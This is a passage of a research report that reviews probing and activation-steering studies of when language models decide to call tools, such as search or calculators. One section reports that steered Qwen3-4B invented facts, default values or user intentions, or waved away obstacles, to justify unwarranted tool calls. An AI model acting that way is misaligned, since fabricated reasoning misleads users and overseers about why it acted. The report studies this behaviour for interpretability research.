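A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The vectors partly aligned in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. The cosine fell close to zero in the late layers at the last token, where the model computes its next word. The 70-billion-parameter model had the same pattern, with final-layer cosines of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues think this explains the mismatches, because the model represents need but that representation is no longer connected to the action by the time the model writes its response.

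The low cosine similarity between the need and action probes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two labels are barely correlated. The Matthews correlation coefficient between needing a search and searching, calculated from the TruthfulQA counts, is only 0.06 to 0.23. Probes for such weakly related labels will usually have different weights, so the low cosine largely reflects that weak correlation.

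Noise could also lower the cosine. About 570 TruthfulQA questions were available for training, but an activation in the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 entries, so many different weight vectors can fit the labels equally well. Even two need probes trained on separate halves of the questions might have a low cosine, and measuring it would show how much alignment to expect from two probes for the same property.

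Need can causally affect a model's decision to call a tool even when the weight vectors of the need and action probes are exactly perpendicular. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, h₁ = n + e and h₂ = e, where n is need and e is unrelated variation. Since h₁ − h₂ = n, a probe with weights (1, −1) measures need perfectly. Suppose also that the model calls the tool whenever the action score, h₁ + h₂, is positive, so the action probe has weights (1, 1). The weight vectors are perpendicular because 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0. But the action score equals n + 2e, so raising need by 1 also raises the action score by 1.

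The need probe in this example has a negative weight on h₂ only to cancel out the unrelated variation. When need changes, the activation moves along (1, 0), which isn't perpendicular to (1, 1). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this difference in three real models. They used a family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction cancels out the variation within classes, as the need probe does in the example. With a large λ, it approaches Δμ. Classification worked best at a smaller λ than steering did. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as Δμ, when the two edits had equal side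 effects on unrelated text. The angle between two sets of probe weights is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one of the underlying properties changes.

The need signal could also affect the decision earlier in the network. A middle layer could read it and write a second signal, which favors searching, along a different direction. Both signals would then remain in the residual stream and could be perpendicular in the final layer even though one caused the other. The partial alignment in the middle layers is consistent with this but does not establish it.

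### From need to action

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B needed the tool for each question in both tasks, whether the final-layer need probe predicted that they did, and whether they called it. In most of the mismatches, the probe's prediction was correct and the model's action was wrong. In many of these cases, the probe's output was close to 0 or 1 rather than borderline.

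This comparison favours the probe, which was trained directly on the need labels. A program that counted digits might also predict need better than the model's actions do, and the same analysis would then attribute most of the errors to the step from recognising a need to acting on it. The analysis also appears to include the questions used to train the probe. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit the labels of 570 training questions almost perfectly, so including them would make errors in recognising need look rarer than they are.

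In a further experiment using only held-out questions, the researchers forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted that it needed a tool, and blocked the call otherwise.

| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

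The probe decides every call in this experiment, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. On TruthfulQA, the probe was wrong about 20% of the time for Qwen and 16% for Llama, but the models' own actions were wrong more often. The probe must have been right and the model's action wrong on at least 10.6% of questions for Qwen and 12.8% for Llama, even if every probe error coincided with a model error. The activations therefore contain information about need that the models' decisions don't reflect.

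The probe contributed less to the largest improvement in the table, because Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only about 14.5% of the arithmetic problems and blocking every call would have removed most of the model's mismatches. On TruthfulQA, the probe clearly outperformed a rule of never searching.

As in the retrieval systems described earlier, an external program turns the signal into an action, so the experiment can't show whether the model itself uses the signal.

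### Steering need and counting searches

Cheng and colleagues also steered along the action direction, which reversed most of the mismatched decisions. They did not steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully reveals a model's internal assessment of need, so they could not have measured the effect. They concede that the result for the need probe "remains correlational".

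The concession is correct, but the reason isn't a good one. The causal question is whether need affects searching, and searches are easy to count. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Take only questions on which the model does not search. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, these include 146 on which it needs to and 494 on which it doesn't.
2. Subtract the average middle-layer activation of the second group from that of the first. The result is a need direction that doesn't simply separate searching from answering, because neither group contains any searches. Remove any component along the action direction as well, since one group may have come closer to searching.
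3. On new questions that the model can answer reliably, raise the activation along this direction to a value typical of questions on which it needs a tool.
4. Count the searches, and compare the result with that of moving the activation equally far in random directions.

If the edit makes the model search more, need has a causal effect within its natural range. The expected effect is small, because Qwen3-8B searches on 32% of the questions where it needs to and 18% of those where it doesn't, and the edit can only be expected to reproduce that 14-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B would be a better subject because its gap is 22 points. As with the installation test described earlier, a null result would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use need when deciding whether to search.

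The choice of direction also matters. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven directions and trained edits meant to make answers more accurate, including a probe's own weights. None consistently improved results on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small.

Sadeghi and Becker have already run an experiment similar to the proposed one, but the action they studied was declining to answer. They asked three models questions from PopQA and collected six answers to each, allowing "I don't know". They counted a question as unknown if none of the six answers was correct. They then steered the models along Δμ, from known towards unknown questions, and counted how often the models declined to answer.

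Steering had a larger effect when the original error was less consistent. When a wrong answer recurred in at most two of five further samples, steering made the three models decline more often, by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. When it recurred in at least four, the increases were 5, 4 and 2 points. Steering along random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 points on the less consistent errors.

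A direction derived from a model's failures can thus change an observable action. However, the model had already declined to answer 68 to 92% of the unknown questions without steering, so the direction partly separates declining from answering. The second step above is meant to avoid this kind of mixture.

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also decline to answer instead of searching. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on multiple-choice questions about news that postdated their training. Mistral Small, a 2025 model, searched on 39 of 191 questions and answered 38 of those correctly. It did not search on the other 152, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information". In those 90 cases, it apparently registered the missing knowledge and acted on it by declining to answer.

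In the same study, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched much more appropriately, on at least 90% of the news questions and only 2 of 200 questions about well-known facts. The comparison with Mistral is imperfect because the models' instructions differed. Mistral's prompt discouraged searches except for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini's did not.

Wording also explains part of these two models' success. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue such as a year or "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a score that is roughly the share of questions a model answered correctly after searching minus the share on which it failed to search. Without time cues, the score fell from about 0.84 to 0.57–0.58. A model can therefore search at the right times partly by recognising words that usually accompany missing knowledge.

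### When2Tool and the cues available to a probe

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces a larger benchmark, When2Tool, on which models' usual error is calling tools too often. Its 18 simulated environments cover three reasons a model might need a tool: a calculation is too large, the model doesn't know a fact, or a procedure is too long to trace reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them without tools.

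The researchers first had each model attempt the tasks without tools, and counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. They then trained a linear probe to predict this need from the last-token activations of all layers together, taken before the model wrote anything. After training on 900 tasks, the probe predicted need on 2,250 new tasks with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models (guessing would give 0.5).

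However, the tasks contain strong surface cues. An easy calculation is "20 + 20", while a hard one multiplies an eleven-digit number by a twelve-digit number. An easy history question asks when humans first landed on the Moon, while a hard one asks when the fictional "Accord of Velmorath" was signed. A probe could therefore tell easy tasks from hard ones by detecting long numbers or unfamiliar names, without detecting the model's estimate of its own ability.

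The probe also worked within each difficulty level, with AUCs from 0.83 to 0.96. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because each level mixes different kinds of task. Among the hard tasks, for example, every lookup of a fictional fact needs a tool but some list operations may not, so recognising the type of task would help the probe. A stricter test would calculate the AUC within one environment at one difficulty level.

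As a control, the researchers trained another probe on Qwen3-4B to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without labels from the model's own performance. They then used each probe to guide the model's tool use. At similar numbers of calls, accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe, which was trained on labels from the model's own failures, and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Those labels helped a little, but the difficulty probe achieved most of the same performance without them. The researchers acknowledge that the need probe may depend on surface cues.

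Ordinary search questions contain fewer of these cues, and probes detect the need for a tool much less reliably on them, though still better than chance. On six existing question-answering datasets, the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.95 on its own benchmark. New probes trained on each dataset reached 0.64 to 0.84.

Both this study and Cheng and colleagues' label a question by whether the model fails on it, which measures competence, not whether the model "knows" it needs a tool. If a model confidently repeats the same misconception in all ten runs, Cheng and colleagues count it as needing a search, although it may have no internal signal of uncertainty to act on. Sadeghi and Becker's result fits this concern, since steering towards "unknown" had little effect on errors that the model repeated consistently.

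Cheng and colleagues collected ten answers to each question, which could help to separate these cases. A model's uncertainty is observable when its answers vary, but not when it repeats the same wrong answer. If the models also fail to search on questions where their answers vary, the case for a knowing-doing gap becomes stronger.

### Changing the decision through text

Cheng and colleagues asked models to say "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool before answering each question. The responses predicted actual need poorly, with an MCC between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic and between −0.04 and 0.19 on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B said it did not need a tool for any TruthfulQA question, and then never searched.

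The statements nevertheless affected what the models did. Asking a model for a statement changed its decision about calling a tool on 18 to 49% of the questions, and the models usually acted in line with what they had just written. Qwen3-8B, for example, contradicted its own statement on only 2% of arithmetic problems. A model's written assessment becomes part of the input to its next decision. These results do not show whether an unwritten signal has a similar influence.

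*Probe&Prefill*, the method proposed in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, relies on this effect of text. A program reads the need probe and, if its score is below a threshold τ, starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the response and can still act against that sentence.

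Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points at τ = 0.5. Calls fell more on easy tasks, as they should, dropping by 0.66 per task compared with 0.24 on hard tasks. A prompt that described tools as expensive reduced calls by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

Results varied widely around this average. Qwen3-4B lost 0.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The 70B model's gain probably has little to do with the probe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 makes more responses start with the sentence about solving the task directly, yet the model's accuracy stayed between 88.3 and 89.2% and its number of calls hardly changed. Starting the response with any such sentence may have helped this model follow the required format.

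Qwen3-4B's own probability of starting a tool call can also be used to choose between the two sentences. At about 0.6 calls per task, this method reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the need probe. The activations therefore contain useful information about need that the call probability does not reflect. However, the probe was trained on 900 labelled examples, while the call probability used none.

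Probe&Prefill influences the model by inserting a sentence that states a probe's prediction, not by editing the need signal. The method could work just as well if the probe detected only the number of digits in a problem, so its success doesn't show whether the need signal influences the decision without the inserted sentence.

Training on examples of the right decision did not easily link the model's internal signal that it needs a tool to its decision to call one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples in which it answered directly when it could and used a tool when it could not. Calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. The researchers note that a different training objective might do better.

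Some failures to act are errors in formatting the tool call. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a partly similar gap between a model's internal information and its actions, in a setting without search tools. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Probes on its activations predicted where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Before the model had reasoned about a move, the probes were always right about the key and the door, and they placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. The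 agent often chose poor moves even though its activations contained this information.

Okcu and colleagues define the *belief-action gap* as

R = max over a of E[g(s, a)] − E[g(s, chosen action)]

Here s is the state of the grid, g(s, a) is the estimated value to the model of the state that action a leads to, and E averages over the states that are possible according to the probes. If moving right has an expected value of 1.5 and the model chooses a move worth 1.0, the gap is 0.5. On average, R was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimates of the state became less certain as the model reasoned. Reasoning therefore seems to have made actions more consistent with the decoded state without making that state more precise.

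The size of the gap depends on g, which the researchers inferred from the model's choices. Before reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A large gap before reasoning may therefore reflect poor value estimates rather than a model that fails to act on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The later values predicted 45.2% of actions, so part of the fall in R could come from this better fit.

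The analogy with tool need is also loose because a search question does not state whether the model knows the answer. The agent's prompt, in contrast, shows the whole grid and states whether the agent has the key, so it is unsurprising that a probe can decode these facts.

Inserted text strongly affected the agent's actions, as it did tool calls. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. When the model assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested move. At probabilities of 0.95 or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

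Edits to the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire activations of up to 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The model still had access to the earlier reasoning text during these edits, which may have limited their effect. The single-direction edit also targeted the choice of move, not the agent's beliefs about the grid. For these reasons, Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model fails to use the decoded information.

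## Steering the decision to call a tool

In the grid world, adding a direction for a particular move worked no better than adding a random one. Tool calls are much easier to steer this way. In several experiments from 2026, adding a particular direction to the residual stream made a model call a tool, and subtracting it made the model reply in text. Such a direction controls the decision, but it may be unrelated to uncertainty.

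### Predicting and flipping a call before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, settle on a tool call while reasoning or lean towards one beforehand. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with lists of tools from the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict whether the model would call a tool.

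Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The predictions became less reliable about 5% of the way through the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

This doesn't show that the model has already decided. The prompt that produces the activation contains both the request and the tools, and whether the model calls a tool depends heavily on whether one fits the request. The BFCL examples, for instance, mix requests that no available tool can fulfil with simple requests that one of the tools can. A probe that detected this fit would predict the call well even if the model decided later.

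Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models. They built a difference-of-means vector, v, from the pre-reasoning activations, pointing towards a tool call. They added v at strength α while the model processed the prompt and generated its response. The table shows the share of 100 held-out decisions that flipped in each direction at the weakest and strongest settings.

| Model and benchmark | α | No call → call | Call → no call |
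|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 | 16% | 10% |
| | 12 | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 | 11% | 6% |
| | 12 | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 | 3% | 10% |
| | 12 | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 | 29% | 9% |
| | 30 | 79% | 58% |

The control was a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. Steering with it flipped no decisions, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the results.

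The strength of the edits is a bigger problem. Setting α to 1 would move an activation by the average difference between runs with and without a call. The weakest edit in the table is four times that size, and the one that produced the 79% figure is thirty times. Model C in the first section also responded to a large change in a quantity that had no role in its ordinary decisions. The flip rates therefore show that changing activations along this direction can control the decision, but not that the models rely on the direction within its natural range.

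### What the models write after a flip

In one example, the user asks to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it cannot play audio and tells the user so. With the vector added at strength 12, it again notes that the tool only adjusts the volume. But it then reasons that, since the user may want to play the song and the available function is the volume control, the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and it makes that call.

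Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals and assigned each change to one of six categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other 5, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it, as in the "Baby Shark" example.

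Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that when steering flips the model's decision, its reasoning often rationalises the change. The model does give a reason other than the added vector, but the vector was present while it wrote its reasoning, so steering may have changed the reasoning, which then helped to change the action. Steering had less effect on Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, which fits this possibility. At strength 12 on When2Call, it induced calls in 29% of cases without a chain of thought and 62% with one, and suppressed them in 18% and 49%, respectively. Editing only the activation before the first reasoning token would help to distinguish an early decision from an effect that builds up as the model reasons.

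Steering left some decisions unchanged. When a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, subtracting the vector made Qwen3-4B's reasoning 3.57 times as long, but the model still made the same call. Most of the added reasoning was about whether the weather tool accepts states.

Suppressing a tool call can lead a model to ask the user for information instead of answering from memory. When a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one immediately, but under steering it questioned the format of the city's name and asked the user for more details. In When2Call, the right response is a tool call in about 57% of cases, a direct answer in 12%, a request for missing information in 14%, and a statement that the tools can't help in 17%. The steering vector separates tool calls from the other three responses combined. Uncertainty about what the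 user means should therefore often make a call less likely on this benchmark, whereas uncertainty about a fact should make a search more likely.

### One verb and one vector

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used much smaller edits and a cleaner comparison. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, without a chain of thought. This model opens every tool call with a special marker token, so the decision comes down to whether that marker is the most likely first token of the response. They proceeded as follows:

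1. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. "Save the function body in solve.py" led to a call to a file-writing tool, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" led to a text reply. The coding task, the tool and the other instructions stayed the same. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, using 300 to find the vector and 200 to test it.
2. They patched the residual stream from the "save" run into the "explore" run, one layer and one position at a time. In earlier layers the verb's position mattered most, and in later layers the last position of the prompt did. Patching the last position at layer 24, out of 36, produced a tool call on every held-out pair.
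3. They averaged the difference between the two activations at that place over the 300 pairs. The result is the *tool-call vector*, μ.
4. They added μ to the activations on analysis requests (*explore*, *discuss*, *review*) and subtracted it on execution requests (*save*, *write*, *build*).

Adding the vector raised the share of analysis requests that led to a call from 0 to 100%. Subtracting it lowered the share of execution requests that did so from 100% to 0. Gong and colleagues also measured the effect on z, the model's raw score for the marker token, as a fraction of the gap that the verb normally produces:

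sufficiency = [z(analysis + μ) − z(analysis)] / [z(execution) − z(analysis)] = (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

necessity = [z(execution) − z(execution − μ)] / [z(execution) − z(analysis)] = (32.28 − 24.80) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.04

"Necessity" here means the causal effect of removing the vector, not the need for a tool. Both ratios are close to 1, so moving the activation by the average natural difference changes the marker's score about as much as changing the verb does. This result is much better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour than results from moving the activation by twelve or thirty times that difference.

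The effect also depends on the direction of the edit. In a separate set of pairs, the fitted vector at layer 24 produced calls on all analysis requests and prevented them on all execution requests. With a random vector of the same length at that layer, the model made calls on 18.7% of analysis requests and still made them on 97.7% of execution requests. The random vector had almost no effect at the three neighbouring layers that Gong and colleagues tested.

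A vector late in the network might only raise the score of one output token. When Gong and colleagues translated the residual stream directly into token scores, the marker scores for the two kinds of request first differed by more than 1 at layer 27, three layers after the edit. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for the same problem when a model chooses which tool to call. They subtracted one tool's average activation from another's and added 0.7 times the difference. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of tool pairs.

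They then compared this direction with one built only from the output weights of the tools' names. At the last layer, the output-weight direction worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models they examined most closely, their direction switched more calls and kept most of its effect after they removed the part aligned with the output weights. So at least part of the choice of tool exists before it becomes a preference for a particular word.

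### The same vector with other tools

Gong and colleagues next used the coding vector on requests for web retrieval, database queries and email, keeping its direction but adjusting its length for each domain. On 100 pairs per domain, adding the vector always produced a call and subtracting it always prevented one, whereas a random vector of the same length changed no decisions. Web retrieval is closest to this report's question, but the pairs still differed only in their leading verb, not in whether the model knew the answer.

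A harder test used customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, with up to 15,690 tokens of context and between 16 and 43 tools. At its original length, the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made and induced calls on 70.0% of the turns on which it would have replied in text. The figures for a random vector were 1.5% and 0%. The vector therefore still affected decisions on prompts very different from those used to produce it, but it no longer determined every decision.

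Some requests imply an action without naming one, such as "Is it true that …?" or "I haven't gotten to … yet." Subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1% of tool calls on 160 requests of this kind that normally led to a call. Subtracting 1.5 times the vector suppressed all of them, compared with 16.2% for a random vector.

The random-vector control is less reassuring in some of the six other models that Gong and colleagues tested. At 1.5 times the vector's length, a random vector suppressed 44.7% of such calls in Qwen3-14B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B. Complete suppression in those models is weaker evidence about the fitted direction, because a fairly unspecific disturbance can also stop many calls. On the τ²-Bench conversations, however, random vectors induced no calls in any of the seven models, while the fitted vectors induced them on between 7.5% (Qwen3.5-4B) and 92.0% (Mistral-Small) of text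 turns.

### A default to call and the features that suppress it

In the verb experiment, Gong and colleagues found that "explore" mostly switches tool use off, rather than "save" switching it on. They first tried neutral verbs such as "consider" and "handle", and removed parts of the surrounding prompt. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B begins its response with the tool-call marker.

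| Prompt contents besides the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Role instructions and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format template alone | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which explains how to write a tool call, creates a strong default to make one. The tool description makes that default depend on the request. Greetings, empty messages and unrelated questions never led to a call with the full prompt, so a call also requires a suitable task.

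The template's effect is partly a result of how the experiment measures calls. The experiment counts a call only if the response begins with the marker, and the template is the part of the prompt that shows the model this marker. Without the template, the model might attempt a call in another format and be counted as not calling. This doesn't affect the contrast between neutral and analysis verbs, which holds with the template in place.

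To find what lowers the default, Gong and colleagues decomposed the model's MLP layers with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few active features. If a feature has average activation a and writes along a direction w, its contribution to the gap between execution and analysis requests is

κ = [a(execution) − a(analysis)] × (w·μ̂)

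where μ̂ is the tool-call vector scaled to length one. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on execution requests and 2 on analysis requests, and w·μ̂ is −0.5. Then κ is (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = 1. The feature widens the gap by moving analysis requests away from a call, and it does nothing on execution requests.

Most of the gap forms in layers 20 to 23. Features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much in total as those more active on execution requests. Gong and colleagues interpret the largest group of features as signalling that an action is unnecessary. One such feature in layer 23 writes in a direction aligned with the words "nowhere", "none", "neither" and "nothing". The training requests that activated it most strongly contained the words "discuss" and "explore".

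They then set the five strongest of these suppressing features to zero on analysis requests. The share of requests that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, compared with 2.5% when five random suppressing features from the same layers were set to zero. The five strongest features therefore help prevent calls, but most analysis requests still led to text when these features were set to zero.

Another experiment shows that much of these layers' effect on tool calls comes through the position along μ̂. On analysis requests, Gong and colleagues replaced all MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 with those from the matching execution requests, which raised the call rate from 3.0% to 95.0%. When they then restored only the original position along μ̂ at layer 24, the rate fell to 0%. When they instead restored everything except that position, the rate was 99.5%.

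This is the downstream rescue that Che and Li accept as evidence of use. On execution requests, the same exchange lowered the call rate only from 100% to 93.0%, so there was little to rescue. Together with the ratios above, the result is still good evidence that Qwen3-8B ordinarily uses this direction when deciding whether to call a tool on these coding requests.

The suppressing features may not respond to what their label suggests. Gong and colleagues tested requests to "review" and requests to "write" with each of two tools, one that writes files and one that submits reviews. The model called the file-writing tool on 4% of "review" requests and all "write" requests. It called the review tool on all "review" requests and 34% of "write" requests. The decision depends on whether the tool does what the user asked for, which is different from whether the model could manage without it.

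### Separate vectors for code, search and questions

A clarifying question can also be a tool call if the system provides a tool for asking the user. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered models' use of such questions, searches and code execution. They required five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to start every step with a heading: Reasoning, Code, Search, AskUser or Final Response. The heading therefore determines the model's next action.

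For each tool, Chen and colleagues took the average activation at the symbol that opens a Reasoning heading and subtracted the average at the symbol that opens the tool's heading. Adding this vector should move the model away from that tool. They added it once at each new heading, without rescaling it. In a second condition, they instead removed the part of the activation along the vector.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the general pattern. Uses are averages per task.

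| Task and tool | Uses, no edit | Uses, vector added | Uses, vector removed | Score, no edit | Score, vector added | Score, vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code | 1.93 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
| Current facts, search | 2.05 | 1.50 | 3.87 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Vague requests, questions to the user | 3.77 | 1.32 | 4.20 | 54.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The scores in the first two rows are accuracy, and those in the last row measure how many missing details the model recovered. Adding the vector lowered tool use for every model and task, except that Mistral-Nemo's use of search rose from 1.19 to 1.20.

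In the last row, removing the vector made the model ask more clarifying questions than usual but recover far fewer of the details it needed. If the edit had made the model more aware of what was missing, its questions would probably have improved. Instead, the edit seems to have changed how readily the model asks, without a matching change in whether it knows what to ask about.

The vectors partly depend on the words and layout of the headings. On the mathematics tasks, the Code vector removed 94.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's tool use under the original heading, 70.3% when the heading was "Action_B", and 55.5% when it was "Execute". It removed 63.9% when the model wrote its actions in JSON, a structured data format with no such headings, but a vector built from JSON removed only 15.5% when the model used headings. The Code vector therefore carries something about the action beyond the word "Code",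 but it doesn't work equally well in every format.

### Geometry that does not match the effect

The cosine between a suppression vector and the model's activations was close to zero at Reasoning headings. At tool headings it was negative overall, but the values varied widely and had two peaks. If the vector belonged to a simple linear code for tool use, the activations at tool headings would consistently point away from it. Chen and colleagues did not expect that consistency, because the tools are defined only in the prompt, not in the model's weights.

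This makes it puzzling that removing the part of an activation that lies along the vector increased tool use. Removal sets the activation's cosine with the vector to zero, where Reasoning headings already are, so it should make tool headings look more like Reasoning headings and reduce tool use. Chen and colleagues note that they measured the cosines on unsteered runs, whereas each edited step changes all the later ones. They do not explain the discrepancy.

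One experiment compared several steering directions of equal length in the 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 new mathematics problems. A linear probe separated Code headings from Reasoning headings perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but steering with its weights left 1.235 tool uses per problem. The difference of averages had a lower AUC, 0.945, but steering with it left only 0.235 tool uses per problem. A random direction left 1.680. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a property can be a weak one for steering it, and these results extend that finding to tool calls.

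The vectors for the three tools had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64, and Code and Search were always the most similar pair. Chen and colleagues also selected the 10% of entries with the largest magnitudes in each vector and found that only 4 to 7% of the entries selected for at least one vector were selected for all three. They conclude that different tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

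Neither measure settles whether the tools share a signal. Every vector starts from an average for Reasoning headings, and this alone makes them similar. If the averages R, T₁ and T₂ were equally long and mutually perpendicular, then

cos(R − T₁, R − T₂) = ‖R‖² / (√2‖R‖ × √2‖R‖) = 0.5

so cosines around 0.5 can arise without any common representation of tool use. On the other hand, random choices of 10% of the entries would produce a three-way overlap of only about 0.4%, so the observed overlap is well above chance. Even entirely separate action directions would be compatible with a single uncertainty signal earlier in the network that raises Search when a fact is missing and AskUser when a request is vague.

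### Correcting mistakes with the action direction

In an appendix to their study of tool need, Cheng and colleagues steered the model using the weights of their action probe as the direction. They steered only mistaken decisions, adding the direction where the model had failed to call a tool it needed and subtracting it where the model had called one it didn't need. The table shows the share of these mistakes that steering corrected.

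| Model and task | Needless calls stopped | Needed calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 97.0% | 66.2% |

The edits strongly controlled whether the models called a tool, but these numbers don't show that steering improved the models' judgement. Cheng and colleagues already knew from the ten trial answers which calls each model needed, and chose the sign of the edit to match. The opposite sign would presumably turn good decisions into bad ones. The researchers also chose the strengths after trying several, and report neither the chosen values nor a comparison with random directions, so we can't tell from the rates whether the edits stayed within the natural range.

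A deployed system would need some other way to choose the sign. *ASA* (2026) proposes an activation controller that uses a probe's output to set the direction, pushing the model towards a tool call or away from one. The proposal responds to a gap like the one Cheng and colleagues describe, in which the need for a tool can be read almost perfectly from middle-layer activations, but the model still misses calls and makes false ones. If such a controller works, the decision to call a tool comes from the probe, just as the decision to retrieve came from the thresholds in the retrieval systems.

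### Steering a decision and steering its cause

All these experiments act on the link between decision and action, or on the decision itself. The question for this report is what happens one step earlier. If d is the model's position along an action direction and u is an uncertainty signal, then for small changes the effect of u on searching through d is approximately

change in P(search) = (change in P(search) per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (change in u)

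Steering along an action direction d measures the first factor. Suppose steering one unit along d raises the chance of a search by 50 percentage points. If an unfamiliar question shifts the model's activations 0.4 units along d, it makes a search 20 percentage points more likely. If unfamiliarity doesn't shift them along d, it has no effect on searching through d, even though steering one unit along d would still raise the chance of a search by 50 points.

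None of the researchers built their vectors by varying what the model knew while holding the request constant. Esakkiraja et al. and Cheng et al. sorted runs by the action that followed. Their vectors may partly encode uncertainty, but nobody has separated that part from the rest. Chen et al. sorted activations by the heading the model was writing.

Gong and colleagues' vector, μ, is the least likely to encode uncertainty. Both prompts in a pair pose the same coding problem, so any signal of how hard the model finds the problem cancels in the subtraction if it is the same for both prompts. This helps isolate the verb's effect. It also makes μ useful for later work, because if uncertainty about a fact were found to move activations along μ, the result would not come from how μ was built.

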